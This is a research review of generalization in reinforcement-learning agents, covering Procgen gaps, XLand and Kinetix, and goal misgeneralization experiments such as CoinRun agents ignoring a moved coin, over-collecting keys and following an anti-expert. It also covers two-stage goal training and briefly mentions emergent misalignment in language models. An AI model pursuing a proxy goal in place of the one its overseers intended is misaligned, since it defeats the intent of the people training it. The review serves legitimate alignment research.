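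A generalization gap is hard to interpret without knowing how well an untrained player would do. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured this baseline in eight Procgen games with a player that chose random actions on the same levels. The trained agents practiced on 200 levels for 8 million steps with PPO, a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. On new levels, they scored clearly above the random player in five games, and the results for two others were inconclusive.

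In the eighth game, Heist, the trained agents completed about 29 percent of new levels and the random player about 32 percent, a difference within the noise. Keshari then trained Heist agents for 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel. Their success on the 200 training levels rose to about 69 percent, but their success on new levels stayed at about 30 percent. Keshari's training budgets were small, so these scores are not the best that current methods can reach.

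In CoinRun, Keshari's agents did only moderately well on both training levels and new ones. They scored 5.72 on new levels, compared with 3.28 for random play, and their scores on the two sets differed by only 0.02 points. A gap that small doesn't by itself show good transfer, because an agent that has learned nothing also has a gap of about zero.

Low scores can also be misleading, because they can depend on whether the tester samples from the policy's action probabilities or always takes the most likely action. In the game Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes its most likely action may repeat a failing move forever, much like the agents of Ghosh and colleagues that repeated a wrong guess. The Zelda agents that scored below random play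 may therefore have learned more than their scores show, although Justesen and colleagues did not test this.

### Small changes to a familiar game

Other researchers changed one detail of a game the agent had already learned, rather than making new levels. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) did this with Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. They trained agents on the ordinary game with A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning algorithm at the time, and tested them on altered versions without further training. With the paddle a few pixels higher, agents that saw only the screen scored an average of 0.60, while agents that also received object positions scored 11.10.

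Kansky and colleagues built a program that learns rules of cause and effect between objects and uses them to plan. It scored 41.42 on Breakout with the raised paddle, about as well as on the ordinary game. Its designers had built in the assumption that the world consists of objects affecting one another, which is a strong inductive bias that suits Breakout.

The experiment is weaker evidence of brittleness than it may appear. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on ordinary Breakout, so we can't tell how much skill the agents lost when the paddle was shifted. The agents had also trained for only 200,000 frames, and their scores varied greatly from episode to episode.

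*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports a better-controlled test with Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns reward by walking along line segments for the first time, which fills them in, and has to avoid five enemies. The agents trained until their reward stopped improving, after about 50 million actions. In one example, filling in a single segment before the game began cut the agent's reward to roughly a tenth of what it had been, even though the agent started slightly closer to finishing the level.

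When the researchers filled in a few random segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it. The altered games were not much harder to learn, since new agents trained on them earned 77 percent of the original agent's reward when segments were filled in and 90 percent when starting positions varied. The original agent had always trained from the same position, with enemies following a fixed timetable, so it had little need to learn anything more general.

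Agents that trained longer in the same way coped slightly worse with changes to the games than agents that trained for less time. Agents given more varied experience, by starting every training episode with 50 random actions, earned almost twice as much reward in the altered games as the original agent.

### Learning what "not" means

The results so far concern variations of one task. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether agents could combine things they had learned separately. The agents acted in a simulated 3D room and received short commands such as "find a toothbrush". They had no pretraining on text, so they had to learn the meanings of the words from reward.

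The researchers trained an agent to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When they told it to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. In a similar test, an agent learned to lift all the objects but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place more than 90 percent of the time. Both skills may have transferred easily partly because lifting requires much the same movements whatever the object's shape.

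Negation was harder. A command such as "find something that is not a box" told the agent to choose the other of two objects in the room, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers trained agents to obey negated commands for 6, 40 or 100 words and tested them on words the agents knew only from ordinary commands:

| Words negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new words |
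|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

When trained with six words, the agents did worse than chance on new ones, often going to the object they were told to avoid. Hill and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five training objects. That interpretation works perfectly in training but is no help when "not" comes before a new word. It also becomes harder to learn as the number of training words grows, since with 100 words the agent would have to learn a separate list of objects for each one.

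The kind of experience also matters. In another experiment, agents learned to put three objects on a bed and then had to do the same with seven others. Agents that saw a flat grid from above succeeded 40 percent of the time. When the researchers centered the view on the agent, success rose to 60 percent, close to the 63 percent in the 3D room. Agents trained on the same number of objects in all three cases, so no single number of examples makes a behavior transfer.

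### Very large task spaces

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company DeepMind, introduced XLand, a 3D world in which a program varies the landscape, objects, other players and goals. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and the agent receives its goal as part of its input. The final agent trained on about 700,000 different games.

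On new tasks, the agent earned some reward in 95 percent of cases, and the researchers judged the rest impossible even for a human. Its successes included hide and seek and capture the flag, which were not among the training games. This standard is lenient because a single rewarded moment in a two-minute episode is enough to meet it. On a selection of hand-made tasks, the agent earned about 39 percent of an upper limit on reward that even a perfect player could not quite reach.

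The choice of training tasks mattered as well as their number. The researchers continually selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. In one comparison, dropping this selection lowered performance on the tasks the agent was weaker at by about 65 percent.

Some failures closely matched gaps in training. In one hand-made task, the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object. It fell in and could not get out. None of the training worlds had places the agent could not escape, so it had never had a reason to avoid them.

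XLand's code is not public. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) released an open alternative, *Kinetix*, based on two-dimensional physics. Each task is a scene made of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters, and the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without letting it touch a red one. The scenes can include walking robots, a pinball machine and a car that has to jump a gap. The researchers generated tens of millions of scenes and trained agents for 5 billion steps.

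Many random scenes are trivial or impossible, so they used a method that picks scenes according to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This value is highest for scenes the agent solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves. They then tested the agents on 74 hand-made scenes. The agents solved most of the small scenes and a smaller share of the medium ones without having seen them before. On the large scenes, they improved slowly and unevenly. One reason may be that more of the large random scenes are impossible, which leaves fewer useful scenes for training.

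A later study suggests that agents can improve beyond those results. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained with standard setups in Kinetix stop improving before 10 billion steps. They argue that this happens because each update changes the policy too much based on too little data. With more than a million copies of the environment running at once, agents kept improving up to a trillion steps. Agents trained from scratch can acquire broad skills, but they have needed an enormous amount of varied experience to do so.

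### Human feedback

People can teach an agent a new behavior with relatively few judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent and asked which clip was better. A second network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which were made in less than an hour. For Atari games, the researchers used about 5,500 comparisons per game.

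These numbers measure only human effort. The agents practiced far more, since people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of their interactions with the environment. The learned reward supplied the rest of the training signal. Each set of comparisons also covered only one behavior. Judgments about backflips contain no information about how to play an Atari game, and each game needed its own comparisons.

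### A fair comparison with language models

Betley and colleagues changed a language model's answers on many unrelated subjects with 6,000 coding examples, whereas a CoinRun agent needs thousands of levels and hundreds of millions of steps just to play new levels of the same game. This comparison overstates the language model's efficiency, because the 6,000 examples don't include its pretraining, while the CoinRun figures include all the agent's experience, starting with its first random movements.

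The units of training also differ. A fine-tuning example contains a complete reply for the model to imitate word by word, while a step in CoinRun is a single action. The CoinRun agent receives no reward until it reaches the coin, perhaps hundreds of steps later.

An agent that has already trained broadly in its own world is a fairer comparison for the fine-tuned language model. Stooke and colleagues trained their general XLand agent for another 100 million steps on each of several hand-made tasks, which took about half an hour per task. Its reward rose from 39 to 77 percent of the upper limit. New agents with random weights reached about 9 percent after the same number of steps and got no reward on most of the tasks.

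In one Kinetix scene, a car must back away from its target to gather enough speed to jump a gap. Agents trained from scratch on this scene did not succeed once in a billion steps. A general agent that had never seen the scene solved it about 5 percent of the time and became reliable after a little fine-tuning. Matthews and colleagues stress that this result was exceptional and happened in only 2 of the 74 scenes. On the large scenes, fine-tuning usually beat training from scratch, though it was slower in at least one.

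Whether general training is efficient depends on how we count its steps. If we count all 5 billion toward the car scene, the general agent used at least five times as much experience as the agents that failed. If we divide them among the 74 test scenes, it used about 68 million steps per scene. We can count a language model's pretraining either way too, since it serves every later use.

An agent that starts from random weights can therefore build up experience that greatly reduces the training it needs later. But the fine-tuning results in XLand and Kinetix cover only the tasks the agents were fine-tuned on. To look for a counterpart to emergent misalignment, researchers would have to fine-tune a general agent on one task and measure how its behavior changes on the others.

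### Competence and goals

Almost all these experiments score agents by the reward they earn, which doesn't show which goal an agent has learned. In CoinRun, the coin is at the far right of every training and test level, so the results are ambiguous in the same way as those from the mazes where the cheese is always in the corner. An agent that only learned to head for the right-hand end could have no gap between its training and test scores.

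More levels from the same generator would not help, because the share of what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call distinguishing levels is zero whether the agent trains on 100 levels or 2 million. Larger training sets teach the agent to jump over more kinds of obstacles, but researchers have to move the coin to find out what the agent is jumping towards.

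## Experiments on which goal an agent carries into new situations

Langosco and colleagues tested which goals their agents had learned by moving the coin in CoinRun and making similar changes to three other tasks adapted from Procgen. They trained the agents from screen images with PPO, normally for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. Cobbe and colleagues had needed at most a tenth as many levels to close the generalization gap, so a lack of variety in the levels is unlikely to explain how the agents behaved after the changes.

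### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in CoinRun with the coin in its usual place, next to the wall at the right end of the level, and then moved it to a random reachable place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. In their slides, the researchers distinguish this from a capability failure, which they produced by changing the contrast of the image the agent sees.

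"Go to the end wall" and "keep moving right" both describe this behavior. To test which fits better, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, past the spot where it had collected every reward in training. "Keep moving right" therefore describes its behavior better, although the part of its network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates at the wall.

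An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than that, which suggests the coin had some influence on them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten seeds, and found almost no influence, since their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

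When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably in the test. They published this result as a chart without exact rates. A commenter on an earlier account of the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read the chart as showing that this change cut goal failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common, and suggested that the agents might have learned that running right was not enough, but had not become skilled at anything more complicated.

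When Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level during training, the agents still learned to collect it wherever it was.

### Corners and keys

In another of these experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this reliance somewhat surprising, because heading for the exact corner no longer worked every time in training.

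The layout of the two games may explain why a little variation helped more in CoinRun than in the maze. The CoinRun agent starts at the far left, so the coin is always to its right. An agent that runs right and grabs any coin it meets will do well wherever the coin is. The matching rule in the maze, going to the top right and taking any cheese nearby, works perfectly in training but fails when the cheese is at the bottom left. If this explanation is correct, the improved CoinRun agents may still be trying to move right, and may only have learned to collect the coin as well.

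The proxy goal was a place or a direction in these two tasks, but in the keys and chests task it was a means to the intended goal. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed their reward. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

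The researchers suggest that agents learned to value keys partly because they could pursue keys more often than chests. They describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The commenter on the 2021 account wondered whether "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" would fit as well. The experiment shows that the agents overvalue keys, but not exactly which goal they learned.

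### Changes the agent causes, and a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues found similar behavior in a grid world where an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, which earn no points but each destroy the next monster that attacks. The researchers trained some agents in 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always around, and tested them in 200-step episodes. Trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters after about 25 steps. Those trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, and ended up with fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

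In this test, the agent created the unfamiliar situation itself by succeeding and then continuing to play, without anyone moving anything. The training reward was also enough to tell the goals apart, since the agent sometimes ate apples and never earned anything for a shield. The agents trained on short episodes still collected some apples, so their behavior fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters.

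In another grid world, the agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. This agent never stops learning. As it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back. They count cutting down every tree as goal misgeneralization because "chop as fast as possible" had fitted all the agent's experience until then. This case is less convincing than the others, because one could also say that the agent hadn't finished learning.

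In the clearest of their cases, an agent in a 3D world has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode and that it doesn't know at the start. It earns reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, it was often accompanied by an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the order after the expert had gone.

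Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it around the obstacles, repeatedly losing reward, and scored far worse than an agent acting at random. Its input included its past reward, so it could have detected the problem. But its partner had always been right in training, so the agent had little need to learn to check, just as the robotic zookeeper of Ghosh and colleagues had no need to look through the windows.

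The reward function did not reward the agent for following its partner, but training included a separate task of predicting where the partner was, which may have made following easier to learn.

When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Doing nothing useful in this game usually gives a total reward of about 0 or 1, while following the anti-expert gives a very negative one.

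Shah and colleagues caution that many of their examples are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens, because they deliberately designed them to produce it. The partner-following agent, however, came from a project on learning by imitation, and nobody had built its environment to produce this failure. The project's team suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent would learn whom to follow.

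### Color, shape and a thousand agents

In their remaining maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line first. An earlier version with different objects gave a similar result, with an agent trained to find a yellow gem choosing a yellow star over a red gem. Neither choice was wrong, since the training reward was consistent with both "find yellow things" and "find lines", but the agents seemed to have a bias towards color.

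Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied where this preference comes from. They first found a problem with the original test. The software shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the red line disappear about half the time and the yellow gem only about 20 percent of the time. In many of the original trials, the agent may have gone to the gem because it could not see the line.

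The researchers built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends, pure colors and objects that stayed visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. They also needed a baseline, because an agent on its way to one object will sometimes step on the other. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so they counted reaching one object first in 80 percent of episodes as a full preference for it.

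The first 100 agents were trained identically except for the seed, which set both their starting weights and the mazes they trained in. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. Most still navigated well.

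The explanation is that the agent receives color as three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those grids, and an agent that learns to find it using either one does equally well in training. On a black background, a green line is invisible in the red grid. An agent that relies on the red grid will therefore see only the yellow gem and go to it, while an agent that relies on the green grid will see both objects.

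To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. The researchers conclude that the apparent preference for color over shape came mainly from an arbitrary choice of color channel.

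The choice of channel does not explain all the variation. An agent that relies on green can see both a green line and a yellow gem, so if it goes to the line, it may have learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel, and expected them all to generalize in the same way. But given a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose the line and half chose the gem, and the researchers say they don't know why. They also note that their mazes may have been too simple for agents to learn any meaningful generalization.

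They then trained 512 agents to find a white line, again changing only the seed. One was very capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, which none of the other 511 did. Another did worse than random when choosing between lines of pure red, green or blue.

A single trained agent is therefore weak evidence about a training method. Testing it in a thousand mazes measures that agent's preference accurately, but doesn't show how other agents trained the same way would behave. Training ten agents with different seeds is better, but even if all ten behave alike, a quarter of all runs could still turn out differently, since ten runs would miss a minority of that size about 6 percent of the time. A researcher would need to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an outlier that occurs once in 512 runs.

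The CoinRun result holds up well by this standard. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behavior across several seeds, and Shah and colleagues reproduced it with ten seeds, another algorithm and another network. A CoinRun agent trained and published by other researchers also ignored the coin. The gem result holds up less well. Its 102 trials are choices in individual mazes rather than separate training runs. The preference also appeared with other seeds, but changing the color of the line made many agents choose differently.

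### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three grid worlds modeled on these tasks to test their theory about rare levels. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. The researchers trained agents with between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 distinguishing levels, as well as with none and with only distinguishing levels, and then tested them on distinguishing levels.

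The usual training method, domain randomization, draws new levels at random from a fixed mix. In the corner world and in keys and chests, agents trained this way pursued the wrong goal until about 10 percent of their training levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The researchers checked that the agents that failed were still competent. These agents did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they were good at pursuing the wrong goal, whether that was reaching the corner, reaching the dish or piling up keys.

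Even with only 1 percent distinguishing levels, the mouse had a lot of experience with them. An episode in the corner world lasts at most 128 steps, so 200 million steps of training contain at least 1.5 million episodes. In roughly 15,000 or more of these, the cheese could be anywhere, and the mouse still learned to go to the corner.

Regret-based methods try to make better use of such levels. The simpler of the two methods tested stores 4,096 levels. It regularly samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret for the agent to practice on. The more advanced method also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the altered copies if the agent's regret is high in those too. This can produce many similar mazes from one rare maze with the cheese in the middle.

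Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. A practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also used a program that solves each level exactly, which would not be available in most real tasks.

In the corner world, every regret-based method led the mouse to the cheese when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The more advanced method with exact regret was robust in all three worlds, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The regret-based methods took up to twice as long to run because they play extra episodes to judge the levels. In the dish world, longer ordinary training eventually fixed the problem when 1 level in 1,000 was distinguishing, but when such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps did less than most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

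The results fall short of the theoretical guarantee. Each practical method failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too low, because it could not store levels it had never encountered. When there were no distinguishing levels, the advanced method worked only if its changes to existing levels could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Maps of the agents' performance also showed some cheese positions where a mostly successful mouse still failed.

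The advanced method had a more serious weakness in the keys-and-chests environment, where it did worse than ordinary random training when it used the practical estimate of regret. For example, if a level has 3 chests and an agent busy collecting keys has never opened more than 1, the best return on record is 1. If the agent's current return is also 1, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is about 2. Chests are scarce in the levels that distinguish the goals, so an agent rarely gets a high return there by chance. The method therefore discards levels that could have corrected the agent.

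The researchers also tried choosing levels by low return instead of high regret. In the corner world, walls sealed off the cheese in usually about 80 percent of the levels stored this way, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary levels. Agents trained this way did poorly everywhere, including ordinary levels.

CoinRun agents improved greatly when the coin was placed at random in 2 percent of training levels, while the corner and key worlds needed a share of about 10 percent under ordinary training. These figures don't necessarily conflict. Langosco and colleagues did not test shares between zero and 2 percent, so the smallest share that helps in CoinRun is unknown. The games, networks and ways of supplying levels also differed, and a CoinRun agent that runs right has less to unlearn.

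The threshold can also depend on how the picture is encoded. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had deliberately made the dish easier to notice than the cheese by repeating its position in six input channels, while the cheese had one. When they gave the dish a single channel as well, even ordinary training became fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels. Like the preference for a yellow gem, the choice between cheese and dish depended partly on which object was easier for the network to detect. There is probably no percentage of distinguishing levels that is safe in general.

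### A goal or a habit

An agent that always moves right might be said to have a habit that happened to lead to the coin, rather than a goal. The nearest published version of this view is Suau and colleagues' work on what they call policy confounding. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes how an agent that keeps following the same paths picks up coincidental patterns along them and develops habits that fail when it leaves those paths. A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (2025), stresses that this can happen in an unchanged environment, simply because the agent takes a different route. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar distinction: research on goal misgeneralization looks for shortcuts in what the agent seems to find rewarding, rather than in how it acts.

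Researchers who use the word "goal" reply that they are describing behavior. Shah and colleagues say that an agent's behavior is consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, even if it has no internal representation of the goal or desire to pursue it. They also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which they test by asking whether a little further training would be enough for it to do the task well. Langosco and colleagues require only that some plausible proxy goal explains what the agent does. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the Procgen benchmark, commented that there was "no doubt" that the CoinRun agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

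Langosco and colleagues also tried their statistical test for telling an agent from a device that follows a fixed rule. They constructed paths by hand in a 20-by-20 grid to imitate the different kinds of failure. For paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, it gave 0.07. The researchers did not apply the test to the CoinRun agents.

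The test might not favor a goal for an agent that only moves right. In the grid, a device chooses its action according to the kind of square in front of it. A quarter of all such rules make the device go right when that square is empty, so a device already facing right has about a one-in-four chance of running straight across ten empty squares, ignoring random slips. An agent with a goal could be heading for any of 400 squares, and a straight run is the obvious path to only a few of them, further along the same row. The test would therefore favor the device explanation for such a run. The agent that went through the permeable wall 114 times out of 114 looks rather like this, since an agent whose goal was the end of the level would have had a reason to stop.

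Habits are a less natural explanation for some of the other agents. The mazes have dead ends and winding corridors, so a mouse that only ever moved up and right would often get stuck. Depending on where it starts, the mouse sometimes has to move away from the corner before it can reach it. The agent in the 3D world follows a moving partner around obstacles on routes it has never seen. "Go to the corner" and "follow the partner" are short descriptions that predict many different movements, and a list of habits that predicted the same movements would be long.

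The difference affects what happens as agents become more capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a stricter notion, internally represented goals, which covers both explicit models of reward inside an agent and learned representations that play a similar role. It gives the example of an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and a separate model of what is rewarding. If the reward model is wrong, a better world model will make the agent pursue the wrong thing more effectively. There is no similar reason to expect a habit of moving right to become more effective. The behavioral experiments cannot show which kind of agent they produced, because either kind could run past the coin.

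## Experiments on agents trained on one goal and then another

Most of the agents described so far learned one task and were then put in changed levels. Training an agent from random weights on one goal and then on another is the closest counterpart to a language model's post-training. Brown and Young trained many agents this way and measured which objects they went for afterward.

### Two goals in a maze

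Each maze is a grid of 8 by 8 squares, and every square has a one-in-five chance of being a wall. The agent sees a picture of the maze and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and -0.1 for every other step. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. The goal object is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, so there are twelve possible goals. A training stage lasts 3 million steps, with the same goal throughout and a new maze in every episode.

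Brown and Young first trained twelve agents from random weights, one for each goal. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy on a different red or black goal, which gave 96 two-stage agents. They left out blue as a second color because they expected it to work just like red. Another 190 agents, for a total of 298, had one or two stages in which some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that brought no reward.

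Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new color, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which brought the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either. No training maze had contained two rewarded objects, so the training reward did not determine which one an agent should prefer.

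To test whether the agents chose consistently, Brown and Young scored the objects separately for each agent with the Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players. Under Elo, the odds of choosing one object over another depend only on the difference between their scores, so odds multiply along a chain. If an agent chooses a red cross over a blue ring at odds of 3 to 1, and the blue ring over a black plus at 2 to 1, it should choose the red cross over the black plus at 6 to 1. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

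Even a network that responded to each object with a fixed strength and steered toward whichever object produced the strongest response would show this kind of coherence. The coherence does not establish whether such a ranking amounts to a character.

### What remains of the first goal

To see whether color or shape influenced the choices more, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a color or a shape. An agent trained only on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained only on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

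The first goal still influenced behavior after the second stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, and also went for crosses. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than the same features did in similar agents whose first goal had lacked them, so at least part of the earlier preference survives 3 million steps of training on the second goal.

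One likely reason is that nothing in the second stage discouraged the old preference. Without distractors, the blue diamond never appeared again, so the agent never lost reward by going for it.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new goal. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up with a stronger preference for red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained on the red cross alone. This is probably because an agent that already goes to anything red will reach a red cross without learning about crosses. The training records fit this explanation. Agents' rewards often dropped for a while when the goal changed, but Brown and Young point out that the agents whose rewards did not drop were already pursuing a feature of the new goal.

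Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking." An animal that has learned that a light signals food will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

Blocking also makes the order of training matter. When the goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second than if it came first. When the goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

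### A model of how the values change

Brown and Young's model, which they call latent policy gradients, tries to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten adjustable numbers, $w$, one for each color and shape. An object's value is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $\phi$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's color and shape. The saliency matrix $S$ determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. If the object is alone in the maze, the model predicts that the agent reaches it with probability $\sigma(v) = e^v/(1+e^v)$.

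The model then simulates training by adjusting $w$ to make the agent likelier to reach the goal. It also gives a small bonus for keeping behavior random, with weight $\tau$. Without distractors, each adjustment follows the gradient

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,S^{\top}\phi$$

The factor $1-\tau v$ reaches zero when the goal's value is $1/\tau$, so learning stops there. The last term, $S^{\top}\phi$, fixes the direction of change, and everything before it only affects the speed. If training starts at $w_0$ and runs until learning stops, the result is therefore

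$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi$$

The numerator is the shortfall, the target value $1/\tau$ minus the value the goal already had. The formula is a projection that moves $w$ to the nearest point where the goal has its target value. A second stage is another projection, starting from where the first one ended.

A simple example uses an identity matrix for $S$, so that all features are equally easy to learn and none affects another. All values start at zero and the target is 4. Training on a red cross starts with a shortfall of 4, so red and cross gain 2 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, red already contributes 2, so the shortfall is 2 and red and diamond gain 1 each.

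| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The middle row shows all three observed effects. The cross keeps its value of 2 even though the second stage never rewarded it. Red rises to 3, more than either stage would have given it alone. The diamond reaches only 1, but it would have reached 2 if the agent had trained only on the red diamond.

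In this example, a red cross is worth 5 and a red diamond 4 after both stages. If a maze contained both and the agent went for one of them, it would choose the red cross 73 percent of the time, even though it had trained on the red diamond last.

Reversing the stages would give the cross 1 and the diamond 2, so the order matters. The order would not matter for a blue diamond and a red cross, because they share no features and all four features would end up at 2 either way. If training kept alternating between the red cross and the red diamond, the starting order would matter less and less, with red approaching 2.67 and the two shapes 1.33 each. Brown and Young trained no agent for more than two stages, so this remains a prediction.

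### How well the model fits

The real agents did not find all features equally easy, so Brown and Young estimated the saliency matrix from their data. With the two other settings, this gave 57 numbers to fit, shared by all 298 agents. They compared the model with simpler versions by measuring how far the predicted choices were from the real ones, where 0 would be a perfect match:

| Model | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents only |
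|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same model, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model's predictions are clearly worse when it uses only the last stage, which supports the finding that the first goal has a lasting influence. The evidence for the model's account of order is weaker, since a version that ignores order fits almost as well. This may be partly because order should matter mainly for 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors. Of the other 56, 48 had goals with no common feature and 8 trained on the same goal twice. The gap between the two versions is wider in the harder test of predicting two-stage agents after fitting the model only to one-stage agents.

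The experiment was also limited to one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. Averaging over many agents partly makes up for the single seed, but the result for a particular sequence of goals, such as the blue diamond followed by the red cross, could differ with another seed. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape, which works for objects defined by only those two features but may not work for goals such as keeping a partner safe.

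### Shape or color

Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than color. This seems to conflict with the earlier test in which an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line.

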